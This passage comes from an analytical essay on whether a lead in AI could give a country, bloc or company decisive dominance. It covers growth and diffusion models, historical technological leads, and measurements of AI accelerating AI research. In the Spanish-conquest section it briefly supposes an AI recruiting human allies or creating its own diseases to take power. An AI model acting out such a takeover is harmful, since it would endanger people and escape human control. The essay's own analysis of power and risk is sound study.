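Sytsma's model keeps its parameters constant for 20 years. But the follower may find it easier to copy as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if diffusion strengthened in this way, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. The model also leaves out accidents, loss of control over AI, third countries and alliances.

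A DEA remains possible in a version of Sytsma's model where AI can only partly replace people. Each additional unit of AI then adds less to output, which weakens the feedback through deployment. In the flywheel example above, p × q would still exceed the fading rates if it fell by half, from 0.09 to 0.045.

The assumption that one bloc starts ahead in everything is more questionable. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies as systems of many interacting agents, and separates AI that helps workers from AI that produces on its own. In the simulation, when AI is a tool, the United States keeps a stable lead in output because of its computing infrastructure, mature technology and business software. When AI produces independently, growth depends on the number and capability of AI agents. Both are rising quickly in China, which gives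 it strong potential to catch up if those trends continue.

A split lead of this kind can reverse the outcome in Sytsma's model too. In the flywheel example, a lead in deployment counts for 92 percent as much as an equal lead in technology. If one country's AI were 20 percent better, but its rival had 25 percent more labor per person because it used more AI, the rival would eventually pull away and end up with better AI as well.

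The model also omits trade between the blocs, although trade is one of the main ways to spread technology and share its gains.

### A country that outgrows the world

Trade is central to Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the article speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

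Davidson starts from the idea that once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labor, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, following the same kind of hyperbolic curve that modelers use for self-improving AI. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

In one of his examples, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, which is a lead of 14 years at today's growth of 3 percent a year. If both economies follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, and its economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

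### Why half of world output matters

The example assumes that each country grows by itself. But countries trade, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the rest of the world continued to trade among themselves, the other countries would grow faster than the United States, and the American share of world output would shrink towards zero.

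Davidson's argument needs a country or bloc with more than half of world output, because such a country could refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else. It could therefore insist on terms of trade that let it keep pulling ahead. A country with a quarter of world output would not have this leverage, and Davidson thinks the natural bargain would then keep everybody's share about constant. He points out that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

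Starting with just over half of world output may not be enough for dominance in practice. Suppose two blocs have 60 and 40 percent of world output and initially grow by 6 and 4 percent a year. Their growth rates rise in proportion to their size, and nothing passes between them. The larger bloc reaches 90 percent of world output after about 15.6 years, a year before its growth would become infinite. If the blocs instead start with 51 and 49 percent, the larger has only 60 percent after 18 years and reaches 90 percent about five weeks before its growth would become infinite. Any ceiling on growth would probably take effect before then.

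Davidson suggests that leading in AI could by itself raise a country's share of world output above half. If the ratio of a country's output to everyone else's rose eightfold, as Britain's share of world output did between 1500 and 1900, the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total and China two thirds. But Britain went from 1 percent to 8 percent, so its rise is weak evidence about whether a country can go from a quarter to three quarters. Davidson's other candidate, the United States and its allies together, already produces more than half.

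### Supply chains and the price of going alone

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on companies in many countries. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be expensive, and supposes it would cut every country's output to a third. A country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grows more slowly for a time but never falls. If output doubles every year or faster, the country might soon make up the loss.

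This reply assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would then produce the same amount. Which side loses more depends on who holds the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to replace.

Going alone would also break up the larger coalition. Like Bostrom's conspirators, a majority that outgrew the rest could later split in the same way, so its members have a reason not to start. Davidson answers that people take such risks in coups, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might make binding promises possible, and that a single country's government can stop its own regions from breaking away. He finds the ideology and government answers the most convincing. However, the government answer applies only to a single country, and the bloc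 that already has more than half of world output consists of many countries.

### Diffusion and the firms that cause it

Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block such copying, and its own companies would work against that effort.

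Each sale of AI abroad that helps customers copy American products lowers the American share of future output, but neither the seller nor the buyer has to care about that. A ban on such sales could send the customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson expects most manufacturing to be outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, because most factories and workers are abroad. Robots that build more robots would then start out spread across the world and stay that way.

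Gan models how far diffusion holds a leader back. Each month the follower closes a fixed share of the gap by learning from the leader, on top of its own research. Against a leader that advances steadily, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed each month

In Gan's illustrative setting, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. If the leader gains 3 points a month on a scale of 100 and the follower's own research adds 1 point, the gap settles at about 19 points. If the leader could halve diffusion, the gap would settle at about 38. The gap also widens if the leader speeds up, so diffusion of this strength alone does not guarantee that a follower keeps up during an intelligence explosion.

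Gan estimates that diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, which would make blocking diffusion very valuable to the leader. But this figure follows from assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, the share is 94 percent for a lag of four months, 80 percent for six months and 58 percent for eight.

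Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He sees two ways this might happen. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to control its trade. Or the United States and its allies might extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China might instead do the equivalent with its partners.

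### Who keeps the gains from trade

Even without diffusion, trade passes part of the leader's gains to others. An AI company has plenty of intelligence to sell, but it needs other people's factories, machines and raw materials to turn it into goods. A factory's owners can keep most of the gain if several AI companies compete for the factory, but if only one company has good enough AI, it can charge a monopoly price.

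As a rough calculation, suppose AI creates gains in proportion to existing output, with a quarter in the United States and three quarters abroad, and American companies capture all the gains at home. They would need more than a third of the gains abroad to receive more than half of the world's gains. Competition among them could push their share abroad below a third, and foreign governments could tax what they do collect.

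In the discussion under Forethought's article, Davidson gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the leading AI company offered a poor deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Trying to do without ASML would slow the leader down, and the follower could partly catch up by working with ASML.

Kokotajlo replied that a company with superhuman AI would find a way around this. It could buy ASML, hire away its staff, steal its data, or pay its suppliers enough to build the machines itself. He thought most other industries would find it harder to stay united against such a company, because they have many competing firms. Davidson agreed that ASML was among the hardest cases for the AI company.

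The disagreement is about how long the leader would be the only one with very advanced AI. ASML would have reason to wait for a six-month monopoly to end, but not one lasting years. Kokotajlo argued that a six-month lead would be enough for even a country as small as Israel to become dominant, because by the time others had comparable AI, the leader would own more than half of the industrial capacity that matters for further growth. His argument requires factories and robots to multiply within months, and Davidson was less confident that they would.

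### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging its competitors. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive work, but would still need machines and factories.

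The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Davidson imagines that the leading company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. To own more than everyone else by then, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI arrives. At that speed the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow.

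Davidson later added that faster doubling is more plausible given the AI that would exist after a software explosion, though he still judged the outcome plausible but unlikely. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse trades that help its rivals, but the company would need a government not to intervene while it became an industrial power.

### How a temporary lead could last

Growth must stop accelerating at some point, and followers can then catch up. Davidson thinks that resources in space could prevent them from catching up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system while it was ahead, and keep them after rivals had matched its technology.

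It is much less clear whether a country with 60 percent could claim nearly everything. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, and Davidson leaves the question open. The argument is therefore a better explanation of how a country could make its dominance permanent than of how it would become dominant.

### The bloc as leader

Sytsma and Davidson disagree about whether a country's size matters. Sytsma compares income per person, so population has no effect, and a small country could in principle get far ahead of a large one. Davidson looks at total income, because a small economy that cuts itself off loses more than it gains. Davidson's approach fits the question of dominance better, since a country of ten million people with a hundred times its rival's income per person would still have the smaller economy if the rival had more than a billion people.

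In all these models, diffusion determines whether the lead lasts. In Sytsma's, self-improvement has to outrun diffusion for the technology gap to reinforce itself, and diffusion also determines how strong the other feedback loops must be. In Davidson's, the leader has to suppress diffusion deliberately. *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that a follower may copy the best AI models and still fall behind in deployment and hardware, so a leader might lose its lead in AI models but keep its economic lead.

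Whoever gained a large economic lead would still have to turn it into power over others. CNAS lists five ways human-level AI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political upheaval. It warns that turning AI into power could sometimes be unworkable, for instance if AI costs more than other ways of doing the same job.

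Sytsma's and Davidson's arguments both allow the leader to be a bloc of countries. The only group Davidson counts as already producing more than half of world output is the United States and its allies. The members of such a bloc would have to share their technology to keep growing together, and some have companies that the others could not quickly replace, such as ASML in the Netherlands. If an American lead depended on these allies, Washington would have to bargain with them over how the bloc uses its advantage.

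## Historical cases of large technological leads

Anyone modeling a lead in AI has to assume how fast followers copy the leader, and Sytsma, Davidson and Kokotajlo mostly had to guess. Past technological leads show how fast rivals copied and what the leaders did in the meantime. People who think a lead can become dominance tend to cite the European conquests and how quickly old weapons became useless. Critics can point to Britain's industrial technology, which spread abroad, and to the American atomic monopoly, which ended without producing an American world order.

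### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialized first, and its share of world output rose eightfold. Davidson's article for Forethought uses this as a precedent for AI, but the rise took four centuries. Over that time, British output grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the world's, whereas a hundredfold gap in Sytsma's model requires a difference of 26 points a year.

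Parliament tried for more than a century to keep Britain's new industries at home. In 1719 it forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country, according to a history from the publisher Grove Atlantic. The main worry then was losing iron founders and watchmakers. After the middle of the century the main worry was textiles, and Parliament also banned the export of tools and machinery. Reliable textbooks and technical journals hardly existed, so the best way to steal an invention was to bribe a skilled workman.

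The French government acquired English technology for decades through John Holker, a Catholic Jacobite from near Manchester. Holker collected samples of English products, tools and minerals and enticed experienced workmen to France, according to *On Early Technology Transfer* by ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites. Parliament responded with more laws. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, traced the policy through Board of Trade records from 1780 to 1843 and found that it became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite officials' ingenuity. Smugglers even loaded heavy machinery at major ports, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article.

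The blogger was most struck by how weak the British state was compared with the American one today. Many foreign companies now take great care to obey American export rules because they fear the penalties. Britain's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a modern government could control chip exports. It is better evidence about whether a government could contain the knowledge in skilled workers' heads, which is how much of AI research now spreads.

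Even when rivals could copy a technology, leading in it gave a large advantage over countries that were slow to do so. Bostrom notes that the Industrial Revolution took hundreds of years to spread around the globe, and in that time a handful of industrial countries divided much of the world among themselves. They could not dominate one another, though. Kokotajlo thinks that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

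Silk production may have begun in China around 3000 BC, and China punished with death anyone who revealed the technique or exported silkworms or their eggs. By Bostrom's account, the monopoly lasted more than two thousand years, until a Japanese expedition around AD 300 captured some eggs and four girls and forced the girls to explain the craft. Byzantium learned it in 522. The silk monopoly is probably the longest well-guarded technological lead on record. China profited from it but did not gain power over Rome.

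### How far behind the second country was

Bostrom compiled a table of six twentieth-century technologies that the superpowers valued for military or symbolic reasons. The gaps in months and the last column, which lists the third country to develop each technology, come from that table.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
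| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

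The 36-month lead for the fusion bomb doesn't match the dates beside it, but it fits 1955, when the Soviet Union tested its first full two-stage weapon. The missile row evidently counts missiles in service, because the Soviet Union had already tested one in 1957.

The median gap between the first and second country is 20 months. Bostrom points out that the follower often had help from spies and public information, and that seeing an invention work encourages others to try. But in all six rows, the two rivals were of similar size and each was determined not to lose. The third country arrived at least five years after the first, and 42 years after it in human spaceflight. A leader could be four months ahead of one rival and many years ahead of everybody else, which is roughly how the world ended up with two superpowers.

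Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may resemble AI more closely, because they need no new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers had the main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret. The secret never leaked, but their lead disappeared within a few years because academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

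### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The United States shared the project with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, another wartime ally, which had to rely on spies to learn about it.

Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear program. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated a first strike or the threat of one. Alternatively, the United States could have bargained for a strong United Nations that alone held nuclear weapons.

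In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan. An international agency would have taken control of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted. Rivals may also doubt that an offer to share a lead is sincere. When President Reagan offered to share American missile defenses in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev found the offer hard to believe because the United States would not share even its technology for milking cows.

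Conscience and caution are part of the reason nobody tried the threat, but it might also have failed. One member of Grace's reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs while it built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a huge part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Losing a few more cities would not have crippled it, and Stalin might have overrun the rest of Europe in response. American bombers would also have had to get past a good Soviet air force.

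The reply is convincing for 1945 and 1946 and less so for 1949, when the American arsenal was much larger. The monopoly did not stop Soviet forces from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but it had enough bombs to win a war for much less of that time. An AI leader could copy its software in hours, but it would face the same delay with any weapon it had to manufacture.

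### Small armies and large empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses and a few slow guns, a modest advantage compared with the one people expect from superintelligence.

A member of Grace's group called the Spaniards' edge over the Aztecs and Incas a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because a few hundred men had twice conquered an empire without reinforcements from the Old World. Others objected that European diseases were a major reason for these victories, and that the Spaniards had won by taking rulers hostage. Local rebels also joined the Spaniards in large numbers, wrongly expecting to be well treated afterward. Cortés did get reinforcements from Cuba in 1520, when he took over most of an expedition that the island's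 governor had sent to arrest him.

Kokotajlo answered that an AI would also recruit human allies, so the rebels' role does not invalidate the comparison. That is fair, but if the Spaniards won by exploiting divisions among their enemies, their success is weaker evidence of how large a technical lead has to be. The role of disease is harder to apply to AI, unless the AI creates its own diseases, as in Sotala's scenario.

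People remember the Spanish conquests in the Americas because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same equipment as Cortés, and four of them survived.

Still, Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries. No other case here comes as close to a small force gaining lasting dominance over a large state. Spanish rule lasted partly because the conquered peoples had been cut off from Old World technology for thousands of years. Wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus. A rival AI laboratory that reads the same papers and buys similar chips is far less isolated.

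### Would thirty years have been enough?

Kokotajlo's argument about short leads, which he later withdrew for other reasons, began from the premise that at several points in the industrial age, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. He quantified this with chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of the time. He estimated that if all of Germany in 1939 were sent back in time, it would rate about 400 points above the whole world of 1910.

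His other evidence is about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships replaced those steamships a decade or so later. The *Dreadnought*, a British battleship, followed in 1906. He also thinks a squadron could keep shooting down planes thirty years older than its own until it ran out of ammunition.

A reader objected that the German army of 1939 would run out of fuel in 1910. Germany did not have enough fuel or ammunition in reserve to complete its conquests even in its own time, and it depended on trade, including with the Soviet Union until 1941. The industry of 1910 could not have supplied fuel and steel in the amounts or quality the army needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would either conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed and use what it found there, or reorganize its economy within a year or two and then conquer the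 world. The reader answered that armies could no longer live off captured equipment by then, because guns and railways had become too specialized. Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right and said he was "not a historian".

The objection is strongest against a country that gains its lead overnight. A country that gained a thirty-year lead gradually would have built refineries and steelworks along the way. But it would still have bought oil and ore from suppliers thirty years behind it, and they might not have been able to deliver enough. An AI company that could design far better machines would have the same problem with the factories it relied on.

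The premise is therefore plausible, though less certain than the fleets make it look. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the situation it describes never arose among the great powers. New warships quickly made old ones useless, but rivals copied them just as quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched its own the next year. Germany launched its answer to the *Dreadnought* about two years after the original. The *Dreadnought* also wiped out much of Britain's own head start by making every older battleship obsolete.

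### Electricity and the slow spread of power

AI may be more like electricity than like warships or bombs, which are narrow technologies. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) examines what this common comparison would mean for military power. It studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring most of their benefits after people redesign other things around them. For example, factories gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor.

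That kind of redesign takes decades. Industrial dynamos first appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s. Armed forces were no quicker to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, and the German air force had a complete set of radio equipment in 1938. The United States Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore.

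People at the time also misjudged how electricity would affect war. It mattered through communications, gun control and above all industry. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. People had expected death rays, and as late as the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked a physicist to look into rumors that Germany had one. The American naval officer Bradley Fiske, one of the most farsighted advocates of electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

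Ding and Dafoe conclude that armed forces gain more from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They mainly compare Britain and Russia. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, and its army promoted electrification energetically. But it had few trained electricians and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. Russian troops lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

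To check whether Russia was behind in every technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrow technology from the same period. Russia had 18 modern ones before the war, and the best were as good as any abroad. The check is helpful, but it is imperfect because Russia depended on Germany for the submarines' engines. Ding and Dafoe also warn against generalizing from one case.

Ding and Dafoe's account supports the critics on one point, because it implies that inventing something a few months early matters little. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the same argument about Thomas Edison, who got rich from electricity without changing the balance of power. But Ding and Dafoe disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and erase countries' advantages. They think a country with a broad base of engineers can stay ahead for a long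 time.

Ding later applied the idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, arguing that the country that adopts a new general-purpose technology fastest is the one that rises. In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, Ding said the book explains how new technology would have produced Britain's economic leadership, if technology was what drove it, but does not claim to fully explain Britain's rise.

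Submarines and electricity suggest a trade-off between how quickly a technology gives an advantage and how hard that advantage is to copy. Submarines affected naval power within about a decade, but every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913. Electricity gave an advantage that was hard to copy but took half a century to appear. To become dominance, a short lead in AI would have to produce an advantage that appears as quickly as the submarine's and is as hard to copy as electricity's.

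If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. This assumes that people retrain, reorganize and redesign at their usual pace. Ding and Dafoe note some evidence that the delay has been getting shorter with each new general-purpose technology. It could shrink much further if AI does much of the redesigning.

### A second Great Divergence?

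Historians call the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world the Great Divergence. President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will bring a second one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026). The Council doesn't really answer the question, because it considers the future impact uncertain, and it turns to what it can measure now, such as private investment in AI. Between 2013 and 2024, that investment came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union.

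They also compare AI with the railroads. AI-related investment added to American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, while railroad investment peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854. The first figure is a contribution to growth and the second is a share of output, and the staff acknowledge in a footnote that they could not find the matching figure for railroads.

The first Great Divergence is a poor precedent for a single winner because it separated a group of countries from everyone else, and those countries kept competing and fighting with each other. It has also partly reversed. The Council of Economic Advisers calls the past 25 years a great convergence and reports that the European Union's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025.

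The economists mostly leave out artificial general intelligence, though they cite a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson in which machines that can do all human work raise growth to 45 percent a year, enough to double an economy in less than two years. Their comparison with the Industrial Revolution is about less capable AI, so it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion.

### Machines that design their successors

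In most of these cases, knowledge leaked through people, including Holker's workmen and the spies in the Manhattan Project. If such leaks stop once AI does the research, as Bostrom and Kokotajlo expect, history is a fair guide to how ideas will spread until then but overstates how much they would spread afterward. A rival could still steal the AI itself. The nearest precedent may be silkworm eggs, which multiplied on their own after a thief carried them away, though the Japanese still needed the four girls to explain what to do with them.

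History has no example of the feedback that Bostrom's argument depends on, in which a technology designs its own improved successor. Steam engines and electric motors made countries richer, and richer countries could pay for more inventors, but people still designed every new engine. We can therefore use the historical cases to estimate how many months or years a leader usually stays ahead, but they are much less useful for estimating how large an advantage that lead would give in self-improving AI. A lead of 20 months, the median in Bostrom's table, is a 12 percent advantage if capabilities double every ten years and a factor of about a million if they double every month.

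## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the work of improving AI, so researchers can measure the feedback that Bostrom had to assume. A small lead can become dominance only if this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating and most of the gain goes to the project that owns the AI.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, introduced the best-known measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people, though the model may need only minutes.

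Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

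So progress on this scale is about twice as fast as it was. With a doubling time of seven months, a leader three months ahead has a horizon 1.35 times as long as the follower's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 1.8 times as long, and the ratio would stay there unless the doubling time fell again. The faster doubling may not be due to AI, since spending on chips and staff rose over the same years.

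AI's gains are largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers as it practices, works best on such problems. Research also requires judgment about what to try next. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that was very good at checkable work but mediocre at choosing problems would speed up research considerably, but people would still limit the pace of research.

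### OpenAI's loss curve

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November, knowing they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains the decision. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

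Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If AI's contribution to research caused this acceleration, it would be a dramatic sign of the feedback loop.

A LessWrong user, gw, offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on the loss of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, which fits this account. But a backlog of research would run out, so gw's explanation will be much harder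 to defend if loss is still falling this fast in a year.

Loss also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining.

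The sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the ECI. METR suggested a possible explanation in December, that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A sevenfold change in one factor has not yet produced close to a sevenfold change in what the models can do.

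### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders seldom see how companies use AI to build AI. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called an October report on the subject a "rare look". The most detailed measurement came a few weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use.

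METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

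Whether the trend appears to have changed depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the trend. The unreleased models in METR's chart make that interpretation hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart several ways and preferred a combination of a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward.

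The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI's help with coding was the main cause of the late-2025 acceleration. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from this training a year later. METR itself thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration. Nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible for the first few months but weaker for the latest models, which arrived after Anthropic's staff had begun to hand most of their coding to AI.

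### What eight times as much code is worth

A second estimate is based on code output instead of benchmarks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity, estimated what this implies about research.

Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, output is the product of the two activities, each raised to the power of its share of time. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times the research per person. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. But AI may write wordier code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, so Kwa settles on about 2.5.

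Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With 2.5 times as much labor and the same compute, research goes 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the speedup calculated from METR's later figures if AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration. The two estimates rest on different data, so their agreement is encouraging, but both concern the same company and the 80 percent is a guess.

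Asking the researchers themselves works less well. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff put the median gain in their own output at fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey by the company and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answers too coarse. METR had reason to be cautious, because in its early 2025 trial with open-source programmers, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had sped them up. METR published the result that July and recounts it in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

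Companies can also choose how they describe a number. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report said the factor might already exceed 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

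### From a speed-up to the returns parameter

A company whose research goes 1.7 times as fast will not necessarily keep accelerating. The returns parameter determines whether it does, and modelers estimate that parameter from past data. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a given result requires each year) by the growth rate of research input (labor and computing for experiments). If efficiency doubles 1.2 times while the input doubles once, the parameter is 1.2.

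Davidson and others use r for this quotient, λ/β, which is Burtsev's reproduction number. In the growth equation, r is the exponent. The quotient and the exponent pass 1 together but generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the exponent is 1.5 and the quotient is 2.7.

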